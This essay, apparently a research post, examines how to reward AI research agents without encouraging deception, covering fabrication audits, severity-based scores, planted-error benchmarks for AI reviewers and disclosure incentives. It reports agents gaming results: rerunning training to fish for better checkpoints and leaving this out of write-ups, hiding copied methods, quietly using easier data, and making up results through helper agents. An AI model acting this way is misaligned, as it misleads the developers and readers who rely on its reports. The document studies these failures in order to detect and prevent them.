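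Some of the papers came from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference with AI systems as the main authors and AI reviewers. FabScore found 1,027 fabrications in these papers. The reviewers had raised concerns about 142 of them, a detection rate of about 14% for the errors that FabScore could find. Most of the reviews that caught something had noticed a contradiction within the paper, and only 4% had noticed a mismatch between the paper and its code.

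The accepted and rejected papers differed in how much of their content FabScore could check:

| | Accepted papers | Rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 27 | 27 |
| Number of claims | 2,438 | 1,387 |
| Confirmed | 19.8% | 30.0% |
| Fabricated | 11.7% | 53.6% |
| Unverifiable | 68.5% | 16.5% |

The accepted papers were somewhat better than the rejected ones. Of the claims that FabScore could check, 37% were fabrications in the accepted papers, compared with 64% in the rejected papers. But the accepted papers also had about four times the share of unverifiable claims, which explains much of the gap in the overall fabrication rate. A developer who counted only fabrications would therefore conclude that the accepted papers were far better than they were.

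We would expect this pattern if selection favored work that is hard to check, but it could easily have another cause. Each group has only 27 papers, so a few long papers with incomplete code could account for most of the unverifiable claims. The reviewers also seem to have paid little attention to code, so they are unlikely to have preferred papers because their code was missing.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers could use the fabrication rate as a training reward. But their program does not count an unverifiable claim as a fabrication, so a system could lower its rate by releasing less code. A reward based on the share of confirmed claims would not have this weakness, though it would penalize honest experiments that take too long to rerun.

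Fabrication rates also vary greatly between systems. FARS, the newest system in the study, fabricated only 0.4% of its claims, and FabScore confirmed 98% of them. An AI system can therefore write papers that are easy to check and mostly consistent with their code. Nobody knows whether it would still do so if a developer rewarded it for avoiding flags.

### Leaving out what would count against a result

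The research group Epoch AI found that AI agents can mislead without writing anything false. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to invent a method for training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. They aimed to match a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

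Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as ["purely to fish for better checkpoints"], meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some measures, while GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them.

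The write-ups described the methods in detail but left out that the methods did little, copied existing work, or both. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, probably knew the human method from its training data and based its own method on it without saying so. Owen and Bye could tell because they had the transcripts, but a critic with only the write-ups would have found few false statements to flag.

It is unclear how much of this was deliberate. The models were also under pressure to beat a numerical score, not to avoid flags. Still, a no-flag reward can reinforce only behavior that a model already shows at least occasionally, and in the test leading models sometimes omitted facts that counted against their results.

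### Agents that gave up their strongest claims

Kirgis and colleagues saw much more honest behavior in the two projects whose papers the original authors rejected. They read the agents' logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, which they defined as misleading the reviewer into giving an unsupported result a high score. The agents started with ambitious claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. They also supplied a script to reproduce every result. Five times, a helper agent misreported or made up a result, but the main agent caught it each time and kept it out of the final paper.

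The researchers' collaborators had expected worse. Before seeing any results, seven of the 11 who answered the question predicted that the agents would cherry-pick analyses or examples to get a good result. Some collaborators still thought the agents showed a form of reward hacking by settling so quickly for a negative finding, since that is an easy way to finish a paper.

The choice of model doesn't fully explain the difference from Epoch AI's test. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result, though it had left its reruns out of the write-up for Epoch AI. One possible reason is that Epoch AI set a score to beat, whereas a paper can report a failure and still be complete. With so few projects, this is only a guess.

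The agents did become vaguer when criticized. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that their experiments did not support their conclusions, and the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of designing better experiments. Narrowing a claim to fit the evidence is good practice and can make the claim easier to test. But one of the human experts found the resulting paper so hedged that it was often hard to tell what the agent had done.

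Hedging did not satisfy the reviewers in this case. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and one of its final reviews included a complaint about a long, hedged passage written to rebut imaginary critics. These reviewers judged the whole paper, including its clarity and importance. A reward based only on errors would not have reflected those complaints, and the added caveats would have left fewer errors to find.

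## Can the reward depend on how hard a claim was tested?

A no-flag reward is the same for a claim that nobody could test as for one that survived a full rerun of its code. A developer could instead give a larger reward for surviving a check that would probably have caught an error if there were one. Philosophers of science have long argued that passing some tests deserves more credit than passing others, and their argument leads to a fairly simple score.

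### Tests a claim could have failed

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in the lecture *Science*, compared Einstein's theory of gravity with Alfred Adler's psychology. Einstein's theory predicted that the sun would shift the apparent positions of stars that appear close to it, and the astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse might have found no shift. Adler's theory could explain any behavior. A man who drowned a child and a man who died trying to save one would both be explained as feeling inferior and needing to prove that they dared to act. Popper concluded that confirmation should count only when it comes from a serious attempt to refute the theory. He also noted that soothsayers avoid refutation by making predictions so vague that they can hardly fail, a habit that a no-flag reward would encourage.

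Popper never worked out how to measure the strength of a test, and the philosopher Deborah Mayo has tried to do so using statistics. Mayo (2018), in *Beyond Probabilism and Performance*, argues that passing a test supports a claim only to the extent that the test was likely to expose the claim if it was wrong, which she calls the test's *severity*. If the claim would have passed whether or not it was true, Mayo calls the result "bad evidence, no test".

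One of her examples is a Duke University model that supposedly predicted which chemotherapy would work for a cancer patient. More than 100 patients signed up for trials based on it. Its developers had left out over half of their samples and kept the ones that fit the model best, so a bad model would have passed their test just as easily. When outside researchers kept the test data separate from the data used to build the model, its predictions were no better than chance.

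For a research output, severity is roughly the detection rate, d, which is how often critics catch an error when there is one. Critics also need a low false-flag rate, f, which is how often they object to correct work, because a critic who objects to everything catches every error. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, requires both, since a test must be one that would probably have found evidence against the claim if, and only if, the claim was false.

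### Turning severity into a score

Suppose the developer knows d and f for each output. The output then scores

ln((1 − f)/(1 − d)) if nobody flags it

ln(f/d) if somebody does

where ln is the natural logarithm. A correct claim goes unflagged with probability 1 − f and a wrong claim with probability 1 − d, so the first fraction is how many times likelier a correct claim is to survive. By Bayes' rule, survival multiplies the odds that the claim is correct by the same number. For the open paper in the earlier example, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 9.5 to 1. For the closed paper, they rise only from 1.5 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1. Because the score is a logarithm, a paper that goes through several independent checks earns the sum of its scores.

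| | Open paper | Closed paper |
|---|---|---|
| Score if unflagged | +0.87 | +0.09 |
| Score if flagged | −2.48 | −1.61 |
| Chance of no flag | 84% | 94.8% |
| Expected score | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The closed paper still avoids flags more often, but it earns only about a tenth as much each time it survives. The ranking reverses, and the closed paper earns nothing on average.

When d equals f, both fractions are 1 and both logarithms are zero, so neither surviving nor being flagged changes the score. For the referees in the agent-run journal, d was close to f, so surviving their review would earn only 0.18.

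If the developer has the right values of d and f, a wrong claim cannot score above zero on average, however well the author hides the error. A plain no-flag reward goes to 90% of the wrong claims in closed papers.

The score gives authors a reason to be open only if they are right often enough. An author who is wrong 20% of the time would average 0.33 with open papers and 0.02 with closed ones. An author who is wrong more than about 38% of the time would score better by writing something nobody can test than by facing an open paper's critics. But an untestable paper would earn almost nothing, and a developer could give the same reward for admitting that the answer is unknown.

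The score also needs upper and lower limits, because survival brings an infinite reward if d is 1, and a single flag brings an infinite penalty if f is 0. A developer who saw no false flags in a small sample should not treat f as exactly zero.

The score is the logarithm of a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the evidence. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) measures the value of a test by the average size of this logarithm, ignoring its sign. By that measure, the value is 1.12 for checking the open paper and 0.16 for checking the closed one.

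Mayo objects to using Bayes factors as tests, partly because a poor hypothesis can look good beside a worse one. That does not affect the score, since a claim is either correct or wrong. She also objects that Bayes factors ignore how researchers selected the result, which is a serious problem for AI systems. Suppose a system can revise a wrong claim up to five times, and each version has an independent 60% chance of drawing a flag. All five versions draw a flag only 8% of the time, so the real d is 8%, and a surviving claim should earn about 0.08 instead of 0.87. A developer who lets a system try its drafts on the critic before submitting one has to count those drafts when calculating d.

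### Planting known errors

To use the score, a developer has to estimate d. Several research teams have tried to do this by planting errors in papers.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 of them, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. In one case, Litvak removed the details of preregistration and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged either omission.

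Litvak did not measure false positives, so the study estimates d but not f. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody knows how many were right. With d at 0.71, a claim that survived GPT-5.5's review would earn 1.19 if f were 0.05, but only 0.32 if f were 0.60.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, got a similar result with papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. Their best system found 71.6% of the planted errors, and six models together found 83.3%. They did not measure false positives on these papers either. Users of a publicly released version of the system most often voted comments down for being false positives.

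Two other projects did check the flags. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and also ran each AI reviewer on unaltered copies. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested a checker on 90 planted mistakes, then had researchers examine its 316 flags on 60 real papers.

| Benchmark | Field | Planted errors found by best system | Share of its flags judged false |
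|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | Psychology | 71% | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields | 72% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 71% | 3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 81% | 13% |
| *To Err Is Human* | AI | 60% | 17% |

The last column differs from f, the share of correct papers that get a false flag. The best system on astrophysics, Skepthical, raised 106 flags on 15 unaltered papers. About three of the flags were clearly false, so at most about three of the papers got a clearly false flag. But at about seven flags per paper, few papers would qualify for a reward that required no flags, so the developer would have to count only flags against the main claim.

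Detection also depends on the kind of error. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in astrophysics papers and found that GPT-5.5, given a one-sentence prompt, caught 80% of the numerical errors but only 22% of the errors in how the papers described work they cited. If the developer used one value of d for the whole paper, a system could learn to make the kinds of errors the critic often misses. Zubeldia and colleagues list this kind of gaming among the risks of AI review. They also found that longer instructions raised one coding agent's detection rate by more than 30 percentage points, so a developer would need to remeasure d after any change to the critic.

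*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that models have particular trouble noticing omissions. The researchers gave each model a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two best models tested, scored 69.6% on a measure that penalizes both missed omissions and false alarms. When the researchers inserted lines into poems instead, the three models they tested scored about 99.5%. They suspect that a model's attention mechanism has nothing to focus on where text is absent. Marking the gaps with a placeholder improved the scores considerably.

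Newer models have replaced the ones tested in *AbsenceBench*, but Litvak's results suggest that the weakness persists. A critic's task is also harder than the benchmark's, because the critic never sees the complete version. Leaving something out takes an author no effort, so a low detection rate for omissions is a serious problem for any reward based on flags.

### Why planted errors can give the wrong rate

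Whoever plants the errors decides how hard they are to find. The models caught nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set, so Litvak made subtler ones, often by deleting text. The 71% figure therefore depends partly on when Litvak stopped making the errors harder to find.

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Language models often write them, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that these models may favor mistakes that other language models notice. An error added to a finished paper also tends to contradict the rest of it, whereas an author who makes a mistake early usually builds the later sections around it. Planted errors are also in the text, while many real ones are in the code or data. At the Agents4Science conference, AI reviewers raised concerns about only 14% of the mismatches that FabScore found between papers and their code. If a developer measured d as 70% when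 it was really 14%, and f was 5%, surviving would earn a reward of 1.15 instead of 0.10.

Planted errors can also be harder to find than real ones. With a one-sentence prompt, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found at most 11% of the mathematical errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted. But Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues report in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) that one call to the same model found 55% of 29 real errors in mathematics and computer science papers. Their tool, which divides a paper into parts and uses the model to examine each in depth, found 90%. The papers and prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but an error serious enough to invalidate a theorem may be easier to spot than a changed sign in a minor term. Some planted errors are also not errors at all. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of theirs by hand and judged only 33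 clearly valid errors.

Testing critics on real errors introduces a different bias. Jayaram and colleagues took their test errors from SPOT, the benchmark presented in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which includes only errors confirmed by the flawed papers' authors or a retraction notice. Somebody had already found all of these errors, so critics' results on them are poor evidence of how often critics catch errors that usually go unnoticed.

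Even if each planted error were realistic, the mix of error types could be wrong. *FLAWS* (2025) points out that a fixed list of error types covers only some possible mistakes. It instead plants errors that undermine a paper's key claims, which comes closer to measuring d, since d concerns the main claim. Litvak suggests correcting the mix by assuming that error types critics rarely catch are more common than they appear. If critics catch 10% of the errors of some type, the true number would be ten times the number they find. As Litvak acknowledges, this fails for any type that no critic catches, because multiplying zero by any number still gives zero.

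### Work that only looks testable

A severity-based score gives authors a new way to cheat: making the developer overestimate d. Suppose the developer mistakes the closed paper for an open one and scores it with the open paper's values of d and f. Its expected score is then 0.69, more than twice the real open paper's expected score.

If the developer judges testability from visible features, such as a code repository or a list of random seeds, a system can supply those features without making its claims testable. Many PLOS authors promised open data and then provided only summary tables. *Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing* describes a similar problem in biomedical laboratories, where any laboratory can claim to use safeguards such as randomization and blinding, but the claim is useful only if somebody can verify it.

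An author could also defeat a test based on planted errors. Critics can easily spot an altered number if the paper repeats every number in several places, and they will find plenty of errors if the paper is full of precise but minor statements. The measured d would then be high even if nobody could test the main conclusion. The developer can make this harder by waiting until the paper is submitted, planting errors in the reasoning behind its main claim, and keeping the author from learning which kinds of error to expect.

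### Random audits

A developer can also raise the detection rate by examining some outputs much more thoroughly. Suppose the developer audits a random share a of outputs, and each audit catches a share D of wrong claims, including all those the usual critics would catch. The overall detection rate rises from d to

d + a(D − d)

If D is 0.9 and f is unchanged, closed papers stop earning more than open ones under a plain no-flag reward when a closed paper's chance of avoiding a flag falls from 94.8% to 84%. This requires a detection rate of 37%. Since 0.1 + 0.8a = 0.37, the developer has to audit about 34% of closed papers. If the developer audits open papers at the same rate, the required rate rises to 42% of all papers, because the audits also catch errors in the open ones.

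A detection rate of 0.9 is about what Jayaram and colleagues achieved on real errors, but f would probably change. When they offered their tool to authors at two computer science conferences, only 56% of respondents at one and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Somebody would have to check the tool's objections before they counted against an author.

The calculation also assumes that authors cannot make audits less effective. A human researcher can lose the data before an auditor asks for it, but an AI system's developer can record every experiment automatically and keep the records where the system cannot alter them. Such records exposed the reruns in Epoch AI's test.

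A larger penalty for errors that the usual critics missed and an audit caught can reduce the number of audits needed, because it would fall mostly on papers that are hard to check. Raising the penalty for every flag would not help. If the penalty for an error caught only by an audit were ten times the penalty for an ordinary flag, auditing about 4% of all papers would make open and closed papers earn the same on average.

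This works less well when a developer keeps only the highest-scoring outputs. Audits are so rare that most closed papers never face one, and the top scorers come from that unaudited group. Smaldino and McElreath's simulated laboratories avoided a much larger penalty in the same way. A developer choosing the best of 100 papers could audit the winner before using it, and move on to the next if it failed. A closed paper that passed the audit would be correct about 94% of the time, compared with 62% for one that had only avoided the usual critics.

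*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) added audits to Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. Each audit examined the full record of a lab with at least 50 papers and closed the lab if its false positive rate was in the worst third. Without audits, research quality avoided collapse in 0.2% of simulations. Auditing 1.94% of papers raised this to 95%.

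That is far below 34%, mainly because Barnett and colleagues assumed that audits change behavior. In their model, an audited laboratory puts more effort into its later work, and so do the laboratory it came from and the laboratories that came from it. Without this assumption, a similar level of auditing prevented collapse in only 0.4% of the simulations. Audits also failed every time when laboratories started with low or moderate effort. A trained AI system might respond to audits, since the developer can adjust the whole model after each one, but nobody has measured how strong that response would be.

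Barnett and colleagues estimated that audits would add $169 to the cost of each published paper, or $15.9 million a year for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. That is about $8,700 per audited paper, or a month of an auditor's salary. They also state that one auditor could cover ten papers in a month, which would cut the cost to a tenth. AI review is far cheaper. GPT-5.5 cost Litvak about $0.30 per paper, and the most expensive commercial tool about $50. But an audit that reruns experiments would cost more than one that only reads the text, and Carlisle needed over 24 hours to examine a single spreadsheet.

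At these prices, a developer would want to aim audits where they find the most errors. In the example, auditing a closed paper has a 32% chance of catching an error that the usual critics would miss, compared with 6% for an open paper. Barnett and colleagues suggest using automated systems to pick out problem laboratories for human auditors. However, choosing papers because their results look suspicious would miss many errors, as it did at *Anaesthesia*. It would be better to choose papers that are hard to check, such as those whose analysis an outsider couldn't rerun or in which the critics missed planted errors.

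Some audits should still be random, so that the developer can also estimate d on real errors. An audit of 100 random closed papers would find about 36 wrong claims, of which the usual critics would have flagged about four. That would give an estimate of 11% for d, close to the true 10%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval would be about 3% to 26%. The estimate would also be too high if the audits tended to miss the same errors as the critics.

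## Should missing data and vague wording cost reward?

Audits are expensive, and a developer might hope to avoid most of them. Authors with strong evidence have good reason to show it, so a judge could assume the worst about a paper without data. Leaving out data would then lower the reward without a special penalty. Economists have studied this argument since the 1980s, mostly for firms deciding what to tell investors or customers, and have identified several conditions under which it fails.

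### How a skeptical judge can force disclosure

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Economists call the process *unraveling*. To see how it works, suppose authors produce four equally common types of paper, whose main claims are correct with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Authors know which type they have produced. They can release their data, which reveals the type to the judge, or withhold it. The judge's reward for each paper is the estimated probability that its main claim is correct. For a paper without data, that estimate is the average probability across all such papers.

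If everyone stays silent, the average is 0.6. Authors at 0.9 and 0.7 would earn more by releasing their data, so they do. The average of the remaining silent papers is then 0.4, so authors at 0.5 release their data too. Only authors at 0.3 stay silent, and they earn 0.3, the same as they would by releasing their data.

Unraveling can happen even when critics are imperfect. Suppose that releasing data only gives critics a chance to look, and they catch 60% of errors and object to 5% of correct claims, as with the open paper in the earlier example. If everyone releases data, the judge's estimate that a claim is correct starts at 0.6, rises to 0.78 if nobody objects and falls to 0.11 if somebody does. The weakest authors would average 0.49, still better than the 0.3 a skeptical judge would give them if they withheld their data.

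A plain no-flag reward stops this process before it starts, because authors with good data gain nothing by releasing it.

### Why authors can still gain from silence

Unraveling works fully only if disclosure takes no effort. Suppose that cleaning and documenting a dataset takes effort worth 0.15 of reward. Authors at 0.9 and 0.7 still release their data. Authors at 0.5 would net 0.35 by releasing theirs but get 0.4 by staying silent with the authors at 0.3, so half of the authors stay silent.

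The judge must also know that the author has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't be sure the manager has the information, so they can't treat silence as proof of bad news.

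The same doubt can protect weak research. Suppose half the authors in each group can't release their data, perhaps because they lost it or a hospital owns it, and the judge can't tell who they are. Among the rest, those whose papers are correct with probability 0.9 or 0.7 release theirs. The average paper without data is then correct with probability 0.53, because some excellent papers are among them. Authors at 0.5 who could release their data now do better by withholding it.

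In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) found a similar pattern in a model where investors also have private information. The manager discloses only sufficiently good news, whether disclosure is costly or investors are unsure what the manager knows. They also found that more public information can lead managers to disclose more, even though it might seem to make disclosure less necessary.

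Finally, the judge has to draw the right conclusion from silence, which people often fail to do. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which one player could reveal private information to another. The informed players disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were too trusting when they were told nothing, at least until they had repeated feedback about what the silence had meant.

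The informed players also predicted the others' reactions fairly accurately, and those who expected more trust withheld more. A system in training could learn to withhold data without forming such an expectation, because if its judge were too generous to papers without data, those papers would score well and training would favor them.

The judge must also distinguish real disclosure from writing that only looks like it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies disclosure theory to AI products and argues that companies may gain more from cues that make an output seem trustworthy than from material that makes it easier to verify. The argument is theoretical and concerns companies and their users, but a research system would have the same incentive if its judge were inattentive.

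### Three ways to score missing data

A developer can't rely on judges to be skeptical, but can build skepticism into the reward. The obvious options are to treat missing data as a failure, ignore it, or give the paper the average score of work with missing data. The table applies each rule to the four types of work, assuming that releasing data takes no effort and that, in each type, a fifth of authors cannot release theirs.

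| Rule for missing data | Reward without data | Who withholds by choice | Share of papers without data | Share of those papers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 0 | Nobody | 20% | 60% |
| Ignore (average of all work) | 0.60 | Authors at 0.5 and 0.3 | 60% | 47% |
| Average of work without data | 0.45 | Authors at 0.3 | 40% | 45% |

Counting missing data as failure produces the most openness, but it is unfair to authors who cannot release their data. Such an author with a 90% chance of being right would earn less reward than an author with open data and a 30% chance. A system that could choose its own topics would learn to avoid topics where data are hard to release.

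Ignoring missing data means rewarding papers that withhold it as if they were right 60% of the time, when they are right only 47% of the time. This is still better than simply rewarding papers for drawing no flags, because that can favor papers without data.

The reward for papers without data is accurate if it equals the share of them that are correct, but the developer has to measure that share, for example by auditing a random sample. The share also changes as authors respond to the reward. If the developer started with a reward of 0.6, audits would show that only 47% of the papers without data were correct. Lowering the reward to 0.47 would lead authors whose papers have a 0.5 chance of being correct to release their data. The share would then settle at 45%, so a developer who measured it only once would keep the reward too high.

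How missing data is scored should depend on why it is missing. An AI system's code, random seeds and experiment logs come from computers the developer controls, so the developer knows they exist and can record them with almost no effort. It is reasonable to count these as failures when they are missing, because hardly any honest work would lack them. Honest work may lack patient records or a partner company's measurements, so an average score is fairer for those.

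Any rule the developer chooses has to apply to a list of files fixed in advance. Otherwise an author can release only the runs that worked, and the judge will treat the paper as having released its data.

### Data that should stay private

Some data would be harmful if anyone could download it. Medical records can identify patients even without names, and a study of how a virus spreads might include instructions that help someone make it more dangerous. A reward that required publishing the data would either push research systems away from these subjects or encourage them to release data they shouldn't.

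One answer is controlled access, in which the author gives the data to an approved auditor instead of the public. The auditor reruns the analysis on a secure computer and reports only whether the results hold up. A paper checked this way can still earn a high reward. If the auditor catches 90% of errors and objects to 5% of correct claims, surviving the audit earns 2.25 on the severity score from the previous section, compared with the 0.87 the open paper earned for surviving its ordinary critics.

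Under controlled access, a single auditor has blind spots that a large public readership might not share, and even the auditor's copy of the most hazardous material is a risk. Authors would also have a reason to call inconvenient data sensitive, so someone else has to decide what counts as sensitive. When not even an auditor can see the data, the developer can assign the average score for undisclosed work, though some good research will then earn less than it deserves.

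Some data are also open but unusable, such as a file with unexplained columns or the summaries that some authors posted instead of raw data. The developer can give the released material to an agent that has never seen the project and check whether it can reproduce the main result, rather than count files.

### Penalizing vague research plans

Vague wording is harder to score than missing files because nobody can list in advance what a precise claim would contain. Goel and colleagues came close with their rubrics for research plans. For each research goal, a language model read the original paper and wrote ten requirements that a good plan should meet. The grader saw the requirements, but the model writing the plan did not.

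The grader also applied seven general guidelines to each part of the plan. One bars vague terms and claims to have handled something without explaining how. A plan that promised to "avoid overfitting" without saying how would therefore lose the whole requirement. A plan that never mentioned overfitting would lose it too, which is the main advantage over a plain no-flag reward. The formula was

reward = (requirements satisfied / total requirements) − (1 if the plan breaks the format rules)

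The main format rule was a limit of 750 words. Without it, training had made the plans much longer, since a longer plan has more chances to meet each requirement. A plan that met eight of the ten requirements would score 0.8 within the limit and −0.2 over it.

After training a 30-billion-parameter model this way, the team asked 25 machine learning experts to compare its plans with those of the untrained model. Three experts assessed the plans for each of 100 research goals.

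| Criterion | How often experts preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Overall | 70.0% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The plans improved in most respects but not in clarity, even though the experts' criterion for clarity included not being vague. Some experts described the untrained model's plans as simpler but often vague, so the penalty may have made the plans more specific without making them easier to follow.

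At the start of training, lack of detail was the most common violation. The grader, a copy of the untrained model, rated the plans as steadily more specific as training continued. Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model, gave similar ratings at first, but after about 140 steps its ratings no longer showed the improvement that the grader's did. Goel and colleagues found that the later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the grader's ratings much as filler claims raised factuality scores. To avoid this, they used the model from step 100.

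The guidelines seemed to help. In a test with a smaller model, plans met 12.0% of requirements before training, 19.8% after training with the requirements alone, and 29.7% after training with both the requirements and the guidelines. But the judge applied the same guidelines, so it favored the model trained on them.

### Turning a vague claim into a testable one

A developer can also require every paper to state what result would show that its main claim is wrong. Suppose a system writes:

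> Adding synthetic text to the training data may make small language models more robust.

Almost any result is consistent with this sentence, since "may" allows for failure and "robust" could refer to many things. A testable version would be:

> A one-billion-parameter model whose training data is 20% synthetic text is at least three percentage points more accurate, on average over repeated training runs, on a named test with random typos than the same model trained without synthetic text.

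A critic can refute this without arguing about what the author meant, by training new pairs of models and finding that the 95% confidence interval for the average difference lies entirely below three points.

The precise version is riskier for the author. Suppose the vague claim has a 95% chance of being true and the precise one has a 70% chance. If critics treat them like the closed and open papers in the earlier example, the vague claim goes unflagged 97.6% of the time and the precise one 78.5%, so a no-flag reward favors the vague claim. The severity score favors the precise claim, which averages 0.14 against 0.04 for the vague one, even though the precise claim is wrong six times as often.

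The severity score still doesn't measure whether the claim is worth making, since a system could state a precise, testable fact about a test that nobody uses.

### What logs and code reveal

Precise wording and open data don't show how the author arrived at the result. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied this with two systems that carry out research projects, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist. The researchers invented a classification task that neither system could have seen before and flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A correct method would disagree with the flipped labels, so it should score about 80% or 70%.

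In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist reported a test accuracy of 97% or more. In those runs it had used only part of the data it was given or made up an easier dataset, though it had not trained on the test data. Its papers sometimes did not disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper mentioned it. The researchers found out by reading the code and logs.

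They also examined how the systems choose which experiment to report. They took five candidate projects and swapped the test scores so that the candidate that did worst in training and validation had the best test score. The AI Scientist never chose that candidate before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterward.

Luo and colleagues then measured how much the records help a critic. For each of four kinds of fault, they collected 200 projects, half with the fault, and asked the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash which ones had it.

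| Fault | Caught from paper alone | False flags from paper alone | Caught with logs and code | False flags with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misusing metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

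The critic was right 51.4% of the time when it had only the paper, about as often as a coin toss, and 74.0% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The gap between the detection rate d and the false-flag rate f grew from 3 percentage points to 48. Surviving this critic would be worth 0.05 on the severity score if the critic had only the paper and 1.17 if it had all three.

These figures probably overstate the critic's performance somewhat. The researchers had to insert some of the faults themselves, including most of the cases of training on test data, and they edited the logs to match. A system that kept incomplete logs would be harder to catch. A false-flag rate of 30% is also too high for a developer to penalize every flag without checking it. Newer models would probably catch more faults and raise fewer false flags, but no critic can find a discarded experiment in a paper that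 doesn't mention it.

In *Toward an Engineering of Science*, Ma (2026) argues that a better format could also make a paper's reasoning easier to check. With ordinary prose, each reader has to work out which evidence supports which claim and what the author assumed. Ma proposes that authors also supply a "blueprint", a diagram that links each claim to its evidence, assumptions and definitions. The author does the extra work once, and every later reader saves time. Ma's version is a proof of concept. As with data files, a developer would have to check that the links are real, because a system could easily produce a tidy diagram for a weak argument.

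### When signs of rigor become the goal

Each of these measures rewards a sign of good research, so authors may pursue the sign and neglect the research itself. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) makes this argument against AI reviewers that score papers on replication, robustness or *preregistration* (publishing an analysis plan before collecting data). Citing Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of workers with several tasks, Hullman expects authors to shift effort toward these signals and away from qualities that are harder to score, such as better theory and results that apply outside the study.

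Hullman also argues that the signals are unreliable. A real improvement may fail to replicate because the benchmark is too small to show it consistently, and test data that leaked into the training data may make a false improvement replicate every time. Preregistration suits questions that researchers can define in advance and puts exploratory work at a disadvantage. Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than the Earth-centered one but at first less accurate, so a strict filter for accuracy might have diverted attention from it.

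The same information about a study can help a reviewer with one decision and be useless for another. Hullman used a statistical model fitted to psychology studies to calculate how much a reviewer would gain from knowing whether a result was significant or had replicated. Both facts helped the reviewer judge how strong the effect was relative to the noise, but not whether its reported direction was correct.

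Hullman did not measure whether authors shift their effort, so the size of the problem is unknown. But the incentive is plausible, and an experiment with language models shows something similar.

### Ideas that are easy to run

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a program that turns a written research idea into code, runs the experiment and returns a score. They used the scores to train Qwen3-30B, an openly available model, to propose better ideas. The two tasks were to improve the early training of a small language model and a method for teaching a model mathematics. An idea whose code failed to run scored zero.

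The average score rose on both tasks. On the mathematics task, it went from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of training. But the best score in each round did not improve, and for research the best idea usually matters more than the average one. The average also included zeros for ideas that failed to run, so it could rise just because more ideas ran.

The model's ideas also became much less varied. On the language model task, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round were versions of two simple changes: replacing one standard normalization layer with another, and averaging weights over the course of training. By the end, 119 of the 128 ideas were versions of these two changes.

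Si and colleagues suggest that the model was avoiding ideas that might not run. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, and the model's reasoning became much shorter during training. In an invented example of this incentive, a simple idea that runs 90% of the time and scores 0.48 when it does earns 0.43 on average, while an ambitious one that runs 40% of the time and scores 0.60 earns 0.24. Even with a perfect score of 1, the ambitious idea would average only 0.40.

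Penalizing an idea because its code doesn't run counts missing data as failure. This is unfair because whether the code runs depends partly on who writes it. On the mathematics task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran when it wrote the code itself, but only 42% of the same ideas ran when GPT-5 wrote the code, so many of the failures were not evidence about the ideas.

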